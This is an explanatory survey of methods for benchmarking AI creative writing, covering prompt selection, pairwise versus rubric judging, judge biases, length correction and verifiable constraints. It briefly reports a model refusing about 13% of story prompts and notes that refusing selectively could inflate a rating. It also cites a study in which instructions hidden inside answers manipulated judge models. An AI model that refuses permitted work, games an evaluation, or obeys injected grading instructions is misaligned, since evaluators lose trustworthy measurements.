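With a 100-point lead, model A would win 50% of comparisons on a prompt with k = 0, 64% with k = 1 and 76% with k = 2. Both models answer the same prompt, so difficulty matters only through its effect on k. The ordinary rating formula in effect sets k to 1 for every prompt, so a thank-you note counts as much as a wedding speech.

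### Testing prompts with repeated answers

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single answer is weak evidence of how difficult a prompt is. In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) had four open-weight models answer every question in four benchmarks 50 times. The share of a model's answers that are correct estimates how difficult the question is for that model. If Llama gets a question right in 45 of 50 attempts, the estimate is 0.9, so the question is easy for Llama, though perhaps not for another model.

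For writing, the evaluator can instead have two models of known unequal strength answer the prompt many times, and count how often readers or a judge prefer the stronger model's text. When the true rate is near 50%, an estimate from 50 independent comparisons has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. With three comparisons, the standard error is 29 points, which is too imprecise to decide whether to keep a prompt. Pooling results from many models takes less work. For example, Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* dataset has scores for 72 models on each of 500 prompts, enough to roughly estimate how well each prompt separates models.

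Repetition also makes the overall score more precise, up to a limit. Zhang and colleagues give the variance of the average over n prompts with m answers each as

variance = (μ − μ² − σ²)/(n × m) + σ²/n,

where μ is the average success rate and σ measures how much that rate varies between prompts. The formula also works if "success" means beating a rival model. Take μ = 0.6 and σ = 0.2. With 32 prompts used once each, the standard error is 8.7 points, and with three answers per prompt it falls to 5.8. Unlimited repetition would bring it down only to 3.5, because the second term depends on which prompts the evaluator happened to choose. Using 96 different prompts once each costs the same as using 32 prompts three times and gives a smaller error, 5.0 points.

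Repeated answers can expose faulty prompts too. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Zhang and colleagues looked for questions that Llama 3.1 70B almost always got wrong while giving mostly the same answer. They found 18, of which 8 were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct. Something similar might work for writing, since a brief that several strong models misread in the same way is probably at fault.

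When developers choose prompts by their results, some prompts will seem to separate models only by luck. Suppose two equally good models meet ten times on each of 100 prompts. By chance, each model will win eight or more of the ten on about five prompts. A benchmark made from either model's five would appear to separate the two, although they are equally good. To avoid this, a developer can choose prompts using one group of models and test the prompts on another.

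### Arena-Hard

LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) is the best-known attempt to automatically find prompts that separate models. It aims for a benchmark that separates models robustly, reflects human preferences in real use, and changes often enough that developers can't tune their models to it. It introduced Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, and BenchBuilder, the program that selected them.

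Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, longer conversations and prompts in other languages than English, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4-Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities:

- specificity
- domain knowledge
- complexity
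- problem-solving
- creativity
- technical accuracy
- real-world application

The program discarded prompts with fewer than six of these and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five. It then took two prompts from each of 250 of the remaining topics. The labelling cost about $500.

To test whether the qualities mattered, Li and colleagues took 50 prompts at each quality score and compared models of unequal strength, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. The stronger model's win rate rose with the score, so prompts with higher scores were better at separating these models.

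To score a model on Arena-Hard, a judge compares each of its answers with one from a fixed baseline, an early GPT-4, twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Resampling the 1,000 judgements many times gives a 95% interval for the model's score. Two models count as separated if their intervals don't overlap, which is a strict test because two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly. Among the 190 possible pairs of 20 models, Arena-Hard separated 87.4%, while MT-Bench, an older benchmark with 160 prompts, separated 22.6%.

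MT-Bench did nearly as well as Arena-Hard by the usual measure, rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, scoring 89.9% against 93.2%. But rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, so it doesn't show that most neighbouring models on MT-Bench scored too close together to separate. Li and colleagues therefore also measured confidence agreement, which gives a pair of models 1 if the benchmark and the human votes both separate them in the same order, −1 if they separate them in opposite orders, and 0 if either can't separate them. The average was 90.9% for Arena-Hard and 26.6% for MT-Bench.

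The comparison with MT-Bench doesn't show how much of this was due to the choice of prompts, because Arena-Hard also had three times as many prompts. A better test used two random samples of 500 Chatbot Arena prompts, and the judge compared each pair of answers only once.

| Prompts | Separability | Confidence agreement with human votes | Rank correlation with human votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard | 80.5% | 84.2% | 94.7% |
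| Random sample 1 | 74.7% | 57.5% | 64.7% |
| Random sample 2 | 76.3% | 66.1% | 72.5% |

Choosing the prompts raised separability by only four to six points, so most of the advantage over MT-Bench must come from something else, such as the number of prompts. The choice had a much larger effect on whether the ranking was right. With random prompts, the judge separated almost as many models but often ranked them in a different order from the voters. A likely reason is that when both answers to an easy prompt are good, the judge's biases decide the result. The judge did have biases, since telling Llama 3.1 70B to give as much detail as possible raised its Arena-Hard score from 44.5 to 53.5, and the gain disappeared after adjusting for length and formatting.

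Separability is therefore a poor target on its own. If a judge favors ornate prose, a developer who keeps the prompts that spread its scores furthest apart will collect prompts that invite ornate prose. The benchmark will then separate models clearly, but by how ornate their writing is. Developers can guard against this by comparing the benchmark's ranking with readers' choices, as Li and colleagues did.

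### Why few writing prompts passed

Arena-Hard's filter worked against creative writing, even though creativity was one of the seven qualities it looked for. A prompt had to have at least six of the seven, so it needed at least two of domain knowledge, problem-solving and technical accuracy. Writing an eight-line poem about the moon requires none of these. "Flirty Texting Strategies" was among the topics that scored low, while a request for a program that counts the faces in a video got credit for all seven qualities, including creativity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects.

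Arena-Hard's second release added creative-writing tasks, with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. A filter for such tasks would need different criteria, such as whether a request for a wedding speech includes a situation that a careless writer would handle badly.

It's also uncertain whether a newer model would choose prompts better. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared models' predictions of question difficulty in a large reading and writing test with the measured difficulty. GPT-4.1's predictions agreed best, scoring 0.578 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. All the models struggled to recognise hard questions, and the more advanced GPT-5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. A strong model may be bad at predicting what a weaker one will get wrong, which is a good reason to test prompts on several models before relying on a difficulty label.

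### EQ-Bench's three versions

EQ-Bench's creative-writing test, whose judge was criticised by Surge AI for rewarding ornate prose, has twice become saturated. Its developer explained the changes to the test.

The first version, from 2024, had 19 prompts, and Claude 3 Opus graded each answer from 0 to 10 on 36 criteria. By June 2024 the scores were bunching at the top, and EQ-Bench released a second version that dropped some of the "less discriminative prompts" and added new ones, for a total of 24. It also replaced the judge with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gave the criteria different weights, ran each prompt ten times and reported 95% intervals. Because all of this changed at once, we can't tell from the new scores how much of any improvement was due to the prompts.

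The second version saturated too, and by May 2025 EQ-Bench listed a third. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide to the benchmark, quotes the developer's explanation that the test works by "deliberately exposing weaknesses" rather than by helping models write their best. This gives the judge a steeper gradient. In test theory, such prompts have a higher k. The 32 prompts, each used three times, call for humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual first-person viewpoints, such as an animal's or an object's.

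Testing these weaknesses makes sense. Models can write smooth prose on almost any subject, so smoothness no longer separates them, but an unfunny joke or a character who sits down twice without getting up is easy to notice. Readers also care about these flaws, whereas they don't care whether a story avoids the letter E.

Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams used a much earlier prompt that is hard in this way in *A Confederacy of Models*. They asked people and several models for an epic account of single combat between a pterodactyl and Ignatius J. Reilly, the hero of a comic novel. The scenario was so unusual that models were unlikely to have seen a similar story in training. Some commercial models of 2023 still matched or slightly outperformed the human writers, so a strange subject alone doesn't keep a prompt hard for long.

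Targeting weaknesses has another limit, because the judge is a language model too. If models are bad at jokes, a model judge may also be bad at telling which joke is funnier. Suppose the stronger model truly wins 80% of comparisons on a humour prompt, but the judge is right only 60% of the time. The observed win rate is 56%. On a plainer prompt where the stronger model truly wins 60% and the judge is right 90% of the time, the observed win rate is 58%. The plainer prompt therefore separates the models slightly better, even though their responses to it differ less in quality. A developer should measure the judge's agreement with readers on each type of prompt, since a single figure for all writing could hide poor agreement on some types.

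EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* page includes Judgemark, which ranks judges by how well they grade a fixed set of stories by other models. Its score combines correlation with other benchmarks and the spread of the judge's grades. A wide spread shows that a judge is using the scale, but a judge that rewarded long words would also produce a wide spread.

According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, the developer acknowledges that the third version of the benchmark does not control for the judge preferring its own outputs, and that models tuned for role-play tend to score poorly because they write more casually. A wide gap between two models' scores may therefore reflect a difference in style that many users would not mind.

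### Do hard prompts resemble real requests?

Critics can object that a benchmark's scores become less informative for ordinary users as its prompts get harder, since few people ask a chat model for a romance narrated by a lamp. The best evidence for this objection comes from Shen and Guestrin, who analysed two public collections with about two million prompts from 2023 and 2024. They filtered the prompts and grouped them by topic, which left 289,000 in groups where creative requests were common, and then sorted samples by hand into themes. People wanted stories and poems, but also practical texts such as business proposals and performance reviews.

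Existing tests of creativity mostly covered fiction, often judged by the standards of professional writers. Shen and Guestrin found no evaluations for several common uses, including names and titles, business ideas and job-application materials. These gaps matter because a cover letter affects how an employer compares the applicant with others. A model might write an excellent romance and still invent work experience for a job applicant, and a fiction-only benchmark would not show this.

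The objection applies especially to BenchBuilder. Like Shen and Guestrin, it took its prompts from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. In a sample of 75,000 Arena prompts, only 17.9% had six or more of the seven qualities, so filtering for difficulty discarded more than four fifths of what people had asked.

A benchmark's prompts may not need to be typical for it to predict which model people will prefer. Arena-Hard's ranking agreed with votes on all English prompts far better than rankings from randomly chosen prompts did, even though the random prompts were more typical. But the 20 models ranged from GPT-4-Turbo to Llama 2, and large differences in general ability probably carry over from one kind of prompt to another. A small advantage in comic fiction is less likely to carry over to condolence messages. The type of prompt did make some difference,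 since Arena-Hard's confidence agreement was higher, at 98.6%, with votes on hard prompts alone.

Some developers mix the two kinds of prompt. Hemingway-bench, for example, combines everyday requests, such as bedtime stories and emails to landlords, with what Surge AI calls "frontier" prompts, such as writing in the style of 1950s Beat poetry. Mixing improves coverage, but a single average over both kinds is diluted as described above, and it depends on the proportion of each kind in the benchmark. Suppose one model wins 80% of comparisons on demanding prompts and 50% on simple ones. Its true win rate would be 65% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. A user who makes nine simple requests for every demanding one would prefer its answers only 53% of the time.

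Scoring the two kinds of prompt separately avoids this. A near tie on the simple prompts is then useful, because someone who only needs thank-you notes can choose the cheaper model. The developer can use most of the comparisons on the demanding prompts, which separate the models better, and users can weight the two scores by what they ask for.

Realism and difficulty also conflict less than they seem to, because everyday requests are not always simple. In Surge AI's example, the angry mother's text message to her partner was an ordinary request, but the situation behind it made it hard to answer well. The thank-you note would become harder in the same way if the neighbour had fed the cat for a month while recovering from an operation and had refused payment. Artificial constraints also make a prompt harder, but they risk turning the task into a puzzle. For everyday writing, the prompts that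 best separate models are probably real requests with complicated situations behind them, which developers can find in the collections that BenchBuilder searched.

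## Should answers be graded one at a time or compared in pairs?

A judge that grades each answer on its own often gives two models the same high mark, even when the prompt brings out a difference between them. Pairwise comparison is usually better for ranking strong models, and single grades are better for finding out what is wrong with a text.

### Why single grades bunch near the top

A judge that grades one story at a time has no other story to compare it with, so it has to set its own standard for an 8. Most current models write complete, grammatical stories that follow the request. Rubrics describe roughly that as good work, so most grades land near the top of the scale. The judge that Tutone and colleagues used gave every AI story a perfect 5 for creativity. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two older OpenAI models grade pairs of good answers to 29 tasks on a scale of 1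 to 10, fifty times each. The two sets of answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4.

Grades also bunch together when every model meets some of the criteria. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, re-examined a Korean study in which three language and literature majors scored six student essays and 24 essays by language models on a 100-point rubric. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more. Correct spelling and a suitable register accounted for 8.19 of those points. The models' essays got full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings and for register in 70, so these two criteria can't distinguish one model from another. The graders were people, so the problem isn't limited to model judges.

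Bunching matters because grades are inexact, and a small error can reverse the order of two models. For example, if one model is better by 0.05 points but the judge's preference for ornate prose adds 0.1 to the other's grade, the worse model ranks higher.

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same prompt, so neither model benefits from an easier request. A strict judge and a lenient one can also agree on which answer is better even if they would give it different scores. *SoK* (2026), a review of how to grade legal answers, describes a study in which attorneys judged answers of known quality levels, both by comparing pairs and by scoring each answer with a rubric. Their pairwise choices recovered the order of the levels almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely recovered it. GPT-5.4 also matched the attorneys' orderings better when it compared answers than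 when it used the rubric.

### Mazur's story benchmark

Lech Mazur, who publishes a series of tests for language models, has run the same writing test in both formats. In his *LLM Creative Story‑Writing Benchmark V4*, from December 2025, each model wrote about 400 stories of 600 to 800 words. Every prompt listed one required element for each of ten categories, though it could leave one category open: character, object, core concept, attribute, action, method, setting, timeframe, motivation and tone. The highest-graded story, written by GPT-5.1, had to include a beacon-tower custodian, a broken crystal prism and a "glass humming pavilion", in a tone of "thistle-blown hope".

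Seven models graded each story from 0 to 10 on 18 questions. Eight questions covered craft, such as plot and prose quality, and made up 60% of the score. The other ten asked how well the story used each required element. To combine the grades, Mazur used a power mean, which pulls the result towards the lowest grades:

score = (Σ wᵢ × √xᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the grade on question i and wᵢ is its weight. Suppose a story gets 9 on every question except plot, where it gets 1. Each craft question has a weight of 0.075, so the ordinary weighted average is 8.40. The power mean is (0.925 × 3 + 0.075 × 1)² = 8.12, so the bad plot costs the story 0.88 points instead of 0.60, almost half as much again.

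The grades still bunched together, with 13 of the 23 models scoring between 8.07 and 8.51. The grades for craft and for use of the elements also correlated at 0.84. The graders' consistency may be a sign that they measure something real, as Mazur thinks, but a judge that forms one general impression of a story and repeats it on all 18 questions would produce the same correlation.

In April 2026 Mazur archived the 0–10 leaderboard and began to rank models by comparison. The new procedure has five steps.

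1. A judge reads two stories that different models wrote from the same ten elements. It returns a winner and a *signed margin*, a number that is positive if the first model's story is better and negative if the other one is, and larger when the difference is larger.
2. A program corrects the margins for the judge's preference for whichever story came first, which Mazur calls side A. If a judge's margins favoured side A by 0.4 on average, for example, subtracting 0.4 from each would remove the average advantage.
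3. The program averages the margins for each pair of models.
4. It fits one rating per model to all the pairs at once.
5. It repeats the fit on resampled data to see how far the ratings move.

The rating follows a model that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927. How good a story seems varies from one reading to the next along a bell curve, and each model has its own average. In the standard form,

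P(A beats B) = Φ((r_A − r_B)/s),

where r_A and r_B are the ratings, s sets the scale, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. With s = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives A a 69% chance and a gap of 1 gives it 84%. The Bradley–Terry formula behind Arena's ratings has nearly the same shape, so the choice between the two curves matters little.

The margins matter more. If two models each win five of ten comparisons, a count of wins rates them equally, even if one of them won clearly and lost narrowly. Margins also help rate models that have few comparisons. Mazur lists Bradley–Terry ratings for reference, and these give Ernie 5 and Grok 4.1 Fast the same implausible −14.98, about ten points below the next lowest model. Bradley–Terry ratings fall this far when a model loses all of its comparisons, because every further drop fits the results slightly better. The main ratings, which use margins,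 put the two models at −1.33 and −1.42, in the lower middle of the table.

In the last step, the *bootstrap*, the program draws a new set of stories and judges at random from the originals, with repeats allowed, and fits the ratings again. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ratings forms its interval. Resampling the judges as well as the stories is important because another panel might have ranked the models differently.

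Five models appear on both leaderboards, and they are in the same order.

| Model | Grade in V4 (0–10) | Pairwise rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.51 | 3.04 | 2.54 to 3.49 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 8.20 | 1.66 | 1.48 to 1.86 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 7.60 | −0.54 | −1.07 to −0.06 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7.57 | −1.42 | −2.32 to −0.67 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 7.03 | −3.42 | −3.65 to −3.20 |

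The much wider spread in the ratings proves nothing by itself, because the units are different. Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.1 Fast were tied in V4, and their pairwise intervals still overlap.

The old V4 grades seem to separate models even better than the pairwise comparisons do. Each V4 mean is based on 2,796 grades, and 95% intervals built from the published standard errors do not overlap for about 90% of the 253 model pairs. The figure for the pairwise leaderboard is about 85%, although the two lists mostly contain different models. However, V4's error bars allow for variation between prompts but not between judges, and the grades are so close together that changing the judges can easily reorder the models. When Mazur removed Claude Sonnet 4.5 from the panel of judges, Qwen 3 Max rose from 12th to 9th place and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 7th to 10th.

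### Does a forced choice find a real difference?

Yagubyan argues that a single choice between two answers is often unreliable. Besides grading the answers, the two OpenAI judges chose between them fifty times per task. Their average grades for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points, yet they still picked winners. On average, 13.6% of the choices went against the judge's own majority, and on more than a quarter of the tasks, over 20% did. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the majority of all 50 with 95% probability.

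The small gap in grades could mean that comparing answers in pairs suggests a difference that doesn't exist, or that grades this close to 10 hide a real one. Yagubyan's data contain examples of both. Many tasks with nearly equal grades had unstable winners, which supports the first explanation. But on half of the tasks, no more than about 5% of choices went against the majority, so the judge had a steady preference that barely showed in its grades. That preference could still be a bias. The judges were small models, and only five of the 29 tasks were writing or role-play.

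Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether irrelevant style can change the verdict. They had a model rewrite the losing answer in each pair to be more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering. Four open-weight judges then switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of pairwise comparisons. When the judges graded the answers separately, the order changed in 9% of cases.

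Some of those switches may have been correct, because the rewriting model, o3-mini, was stronger than many of the models that wrote the originals and could have improved them. The low figure for grades is also less impressive than it looks, because judges often give both answers the same grade. Separate grading was clearly better in a separate test where both answers followed all of the formatting instructions, so a tie was the right result. The judges gave tied grades 85% to 93% of the time and declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. But when nearly every answer gets the same grade, as with the AI stories that all got 5 out of 5, the judge is hard to mislead and its grades are little help in telling the answers apart.

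The best evidence for comparing answers in pairs comes from tasks with known answers. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) took five such benchmarks, including the MMLU-Pro exam and GSM8K's school maths problems, and removed any multiple-choice options. A judge saw two models' answers to the same question, without the correct answer, and picked the more trustworthy one. They turned these choices into Bradley–Terry ratings and compared the resulting ranking with the models' true accuracy.

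On four of the benchmarks, the small open model gpt-oss-20b put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order. On the fifth, SimpleQA, it could answer only 4.9% of the factual questions correctly, fewer than any model it was ranking. It still put 44 of the 55 model pairs in the right order when it compared answers in pairs, but only 34 when it marked each answer right or wrong on its own. The advantage of comparing in pairs depended on the judge being weak. The two methods did about equally well with o3, which knew the answers to 59% of the questions. One of the four weak judges, Gemma 3 27B, was an exception and did better when it marked answers singly.

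The result is surprising because almost 60% of the comparisons were *non-discriminative*, meaning that both answers were right or both were wrong. The judge must have relied on something other than correctness in those comparisons. Correcting the ratings for length, formatting and a preference for models from the judge's own family hardly changed the ranking. The judge still ordered 84% of model pairs correctly when only the non-discriminative comparisons were used.

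Remeli and Hardt traced part of this to a habit they call echo, where a model repeats itself after giving its final answer. Weaker models do this more. When they added such repetition to one of two answers, the judge chose that answer 29% of the time, down from 65%. The effect almost disappeared when only one answer was correct. So the judges used a superficial cue that happened to correlate with accuracy.

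Story comparisons resemble the non-discriminative pairs, since stories aren't correct or incorrect. A judge's cues help there only if they correlate with what readers like. Rambling at the end of a story is probably a sign of a weak model. But professional readers dislike ornate prose and model judges often reward it, so a ranking based on it could be stable and wrong. Remeli and Hardt say that open-ended tasks remain an open question and that they did not test models trained to win comparisons.

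### Position bias

*Position bias* is a judge's tendency to prefer a text because of where it appears, usually first. In Yagubyan's study, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer shown first on 21 of 29 tasks, while GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. The bias therefore depends on the judge as well as the format.

Position bias matters most when the texts are close in quality. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, examined 15 judges in more than 150,000 evaluations. Its 2024 version found that the quality gap between the answers had a strong effect on position bias, while the length of the prompt had little. The effect of the quality gap may explain why recent measurements disagree so widely. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), three Claude judges had an average position bias of only 0.020, where 0 is none. But Mazur (2026) found far more when judges compared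 two lightly edited versions of the same story, once in each order. Among the cases where it picked a clear winner both times, the median judge switched to the other version in 45%, and GPT-5.4 did so in 66%.

A judge that chose at random would contradict itself half the time, so the median judge did little better than guess. That is understandable when the stories are almost identical. GPT-5.4's rate of 66% can't come from guessing, so it must often have chosen a story for its position in the pair rather than its content.

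The usual remedy for position bias is to show every pair in both orders. If a judge picks a story 70% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second, the average is 55%, and any constant advantage for the first position cancels out. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends calling the pair a tie, or sending it to a person, if the two verdicts conflict. Showing both orders doubles the number of judgements. Mazur's correction of the margins needs no second judgement, but it subtracts the average bias, and the bias is likely to be larger than average when two strong models write nearly equal stories.

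### Length bias

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers, even when the difference is small. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges compared summaries of news articles, and the longer summary won about 74% of the decided pairs, though it was only about 13 words longer on average. People have the same tendency. In Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), a leaderboard built from users' votes in a chat application, an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

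Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer answer may contain more. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* concludes from controlled experiments that length affects verdicts mainly through the amount of information in an answer. To separate length from information, a 2026 paper also called *Judging the Judges* tested judges on pairs in which one answer was padded and pairs in which one was cut short. Two Gemini models and a Llama model preferred padded answers to unpadded ones, and complete answers to shortened ones. Claude chose the complete answer 96% of the time and slightly preferred the unpadded answers.

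Length bias may be fading in newer judges. *Reliability without Validity* measured length bias below 0.011 for all 21 of its judges on MT-Bench, a set of general chat questions, but warns against extending the result to other tasks. The judges that showed length bias on news summaries were also recent, so the bias evidently depends on the task.

The simplest way to deal with differences in length is to specify the length in the prompt, as Mazur does with his limit of 600 to 800 words. Another is to cut the longer text before judging. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting it to the length of the shorter answer plus 20%, and EQ-Bench cuts every story at 4,000 characters. Truncation works tolerably for advice or a list, but it is a bad idea for fiction because the judge may not see the ending. Under the 20% rule, a 1,000-word story compared with a 600-word one would be cut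 to 720 words.

The third way is to leave the texts alone and remove the effect of length from the scores by regression. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of a baseline model. Their formula estimates the chance that model m beats baseline b as

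P(m wins) = logistic(model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + request term).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The model term measures the model's quality relative to the baseline, and φ measures how strongly length sways the judge. The request term accounts for some requests being harder for the baseline than others. The tanh function flattens out, so the first few hundred extra words count for more than the next few hundred. After fitting the formula to all the verdicts, the researchers set the length difference to zero and recalculate the win rate.

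For example, if a model wins 60% of its comparisons with a baseline, its log-odds of winning are about 0.41. If its answers are usually longer and length adds 0.50 to the log-odds, removing that effect leaves −0.09, which is a corrected win rate of about 48%.

Correcting for answer length made the benchmark harder to game. Telling an early GPT-4 Turbo to be brief or detailed moved its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3% without the correction, but only between 41.9% and 51.6% with it. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with 38 models that improvement was not quite statistically significant.

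A developer could exploit the length correction by making a model cut its answers short whenever it is likely to do badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues therefore shrink φ slightly, so that the regression attributes losses to the model before length.

Arena and Scale AI also correct for length when they rank models by human votes. LMSYS (2024) added a term to Chatbot Arena's rating formula that divides the difference between two answers' lengths by their combined length. Twenty extra tokens count for 0.02 when the answers have 500 and 520 tokens, but for 0.33 when they have 20 and 40. SEAL Showdown has separate terms for length, formatting and loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth after the correction for length, and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

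Regression on length can also remove real differences in quality. It estimates which model would win if the answers were equally long, but users receive the answers as the models wrote them. If a longer wedding speech is better because it has one more good story about the couple, the regression will attribute part of that advantage to length. When evaluators know how long the text should be, it is better to state the length in the prompt.

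### What pairs cost

Comparing every pair of models takes far more judgements than grading answers one at a time. With four summarisers and 200 articles, the study of news summaries needed 2,400 judgements from each judge, because each of the six pairs was judged in both orders. Grading each summary once would have needed 800. The gap grows with the number of models. With Mazur's 23 models, 400 prompts and seven judges, grading takes about 64,000 judgements, while comparing all pairs in both orders would take about 1.4 million.

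An evaluation doesn't have to make every possible comparison, since ratings can link two models through opponents they share. Mazur's pairwise leaderboard used about 9,100 scored comparisons and covered only 134 of the 253 possible pairs. Remeli and Hardt collected 100,000 of the roughly 460,000 possible comparisons on GSM8K and still ranked the models well. But the sample has to be planned. For example, Mazur's project gives priority to missing or undecided match-ups near the top of the table, where the ranking is hardest to settle.

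Comparing in pairs also requires a story from both models. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 53 of its 400 prompts, about 13%, and its rating excludes them. A model that refused only the prompts it handled badly would therefore get a higher rating.

Another drawback is that the ratings have no fixed meaning. Mazur's are centred on zero, so if three models have ratings of 1, 0 and −1 and a fourth arrives that is two points better than the best of them, the old ratings become 0.25, −0.75 and −1.75, even though none of the models has written a new story. The research group Epoch AI, which collects benchmark results, stopped updating its copy of the benchmark for this reason. It gave incompatible scales as the explanation, not bad judging. The copy, *Lech Mazur Writing*, is labelled "Flawed" and frozen at the leaderboard of 8 August 2025, which graded 50 models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in an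 index that needs scores on a fixed scale from 0 to 1. If it had mixed the new ratings with the old grades, a change in the list of competitors would have looked like a change in ability.

Epoch AI describes that leaderboard as the last with absolute grades, but V4 still graded stories from 0 to 10 four months later. V4's grades would not have been comparable with the earlier ones, because Mazur had replaced the judges, lengthened the stories from 400–500 words to 600–800, and changed the rubric and the way of averaging. Absolute grades also depend on which models are judging. In V4, GPT-5's mean rose from 8.43 to 8.63 when Claude Sonnet 4.5's grades were left out, so that judge's grades must have averaged about 7.3, compared with 8.6 for the other six. Replacing one judge could therefore change a model's mean by more than the gap to its nearest rivals.

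A pairwise leaderboard can keep its ratings steadier by fixing one model's rating. SEAL Showdown sets Llama 4 Maverick at 1,000, so adding a new model doesn't push the others down. The ratings still don't measure whether any of the models is good. Remeli and Hardt point out that comparisons can't detect "collective incompetence". If every model on the list writes cold condolence letters, the least cold one gets the top rating.

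Finally, a win rate measures how often a model is preferred, not by how much. If one model's emails are always better by a single well-chosen word and the judge always detects it, that model will win 100% of comparisons, though its user will hardly see the difference. More comparisons make the rating more certain, but the difference in quality stays just as small. Signed margins, which record which answer is better and by how much, help only to the extent that the judge can reliably estimate the size of the difference.

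### When a rubric is the better tool

Grades on separate questions can show a developer what to fix in a model, whereas learning that it lost 60% of its comparisons does not. Mazur's V4 published each model's average on every one of the 18 questions, so a reader could see whether a model wrote good prose but weak plots, and the project still recommends absolute grades for diagnosis. Park and Han's breakdown showed that nearly half of the models' lead came from spelling and register, while the total alone would have suggested that their essays were better all round.

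Single grades are also necessary for deciding whether a text is good enough. A firm that lets a model answer customers' complaints needs to know how many of the replies are unacceptable, and a reply can win its comparison and still be unacceptable. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of how models mark students' mathematics, makes the same point about feedback in education, where a grade must mean something by itself. A student's exam mark also shouldn't depend on who else took the exam, and *SoK* concludes that pairwise comparison, as evaluators now use it, suits leaderboards better than exams.

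Writers who know that a model will grade their answers can manipulate rubric graders. In one study that *SoK* reviews, instructions hidden in an answer, such as a request for full marks, succeeded in 56.9% of attacks on these graders. Pairwise judges were better at resisting at least one kind of attack, in which the writer adds a phrase that raises the grade of almost any text. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also reports that pairwise judging is more open to bias towards length and tone, while single grading is more open to deliberate manipulation.

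Many evaluators use both formats, as EQ-Bench does for its stories. A sensible approach is to rank the models by comparing their texts in pairs, in both orders and at a set length, and then to grade the losing texts on specific questions. A judge can answer "Does the speech deal with the three years when the sisters didn't talk?" without deciding what an 8 means, but asking "How original is it?" would again produce mostly 8s and 9s.

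## What do checkable constraints such as word counts add?

When a prompt includes checkable constraints, such as a word limit or a name that the text must mention, a program can compute part of the score without a judge. These checks are narrow, but the constraints can also make a prompt harder, keep two answers comparable in length, and stop a model from reusing a familiar plot.

### From IFEval to IFBench

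Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) introduced IFEval, the benchmark that made this method popular, in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*. It has 25 types of instruction. Some set a number of words, sentences or paragraphs, and some require or forbid certain words. Others govern form, such as using no commas, writing only in lower case, or putting the title in double angle brackets. The researchers attached one to three of these to ordinary requests, removed illogical combinations, had a model rephrase the rest, and edited the resulting 541 prompts by hand. In late 2023, GPT-4 met every constraint on 77% of the prompts, and PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, on 43%.

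Even these checks have borderline cases. If the prompt requires an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a plain text search won't find it because of the formatting marks. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. For the loose score, a program checks eight versions of the answer, keeping or removing the formatting marks, the first line and the last line in every combination, and accepts the answer if any version passes. This allows for an opening such as "Sure, here it is", but it can also pass an answer that breaks a word limit, because deleting a line makes it shorter.

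In the same year, *COLLIE* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) replaced the fixed list with a grammar that combines smaller constraints into larger ones, at the level of the word, sentence, paragraph or passage. For example, a rule about the last word of a sentence could be combined with a rule about the number of sentences in a paragraph. Its tools search existing writing for passages that fit such a pattern and turn each one into a task, so at least one text is known to satisfy each task. The first release had 2,080 tasks built from 13 patterns.

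IFEval soon became saturated. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that even models with two billion parameters were scoring above 80%, and that many developers were training on constraints made from IFEval's own templates. The paper's replacement, IFBench, attaches 58 new types of constraint to unpublished requests from real users. One requires two statements for every question, another requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!), and a third requires every Nth word to be in French. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on it.

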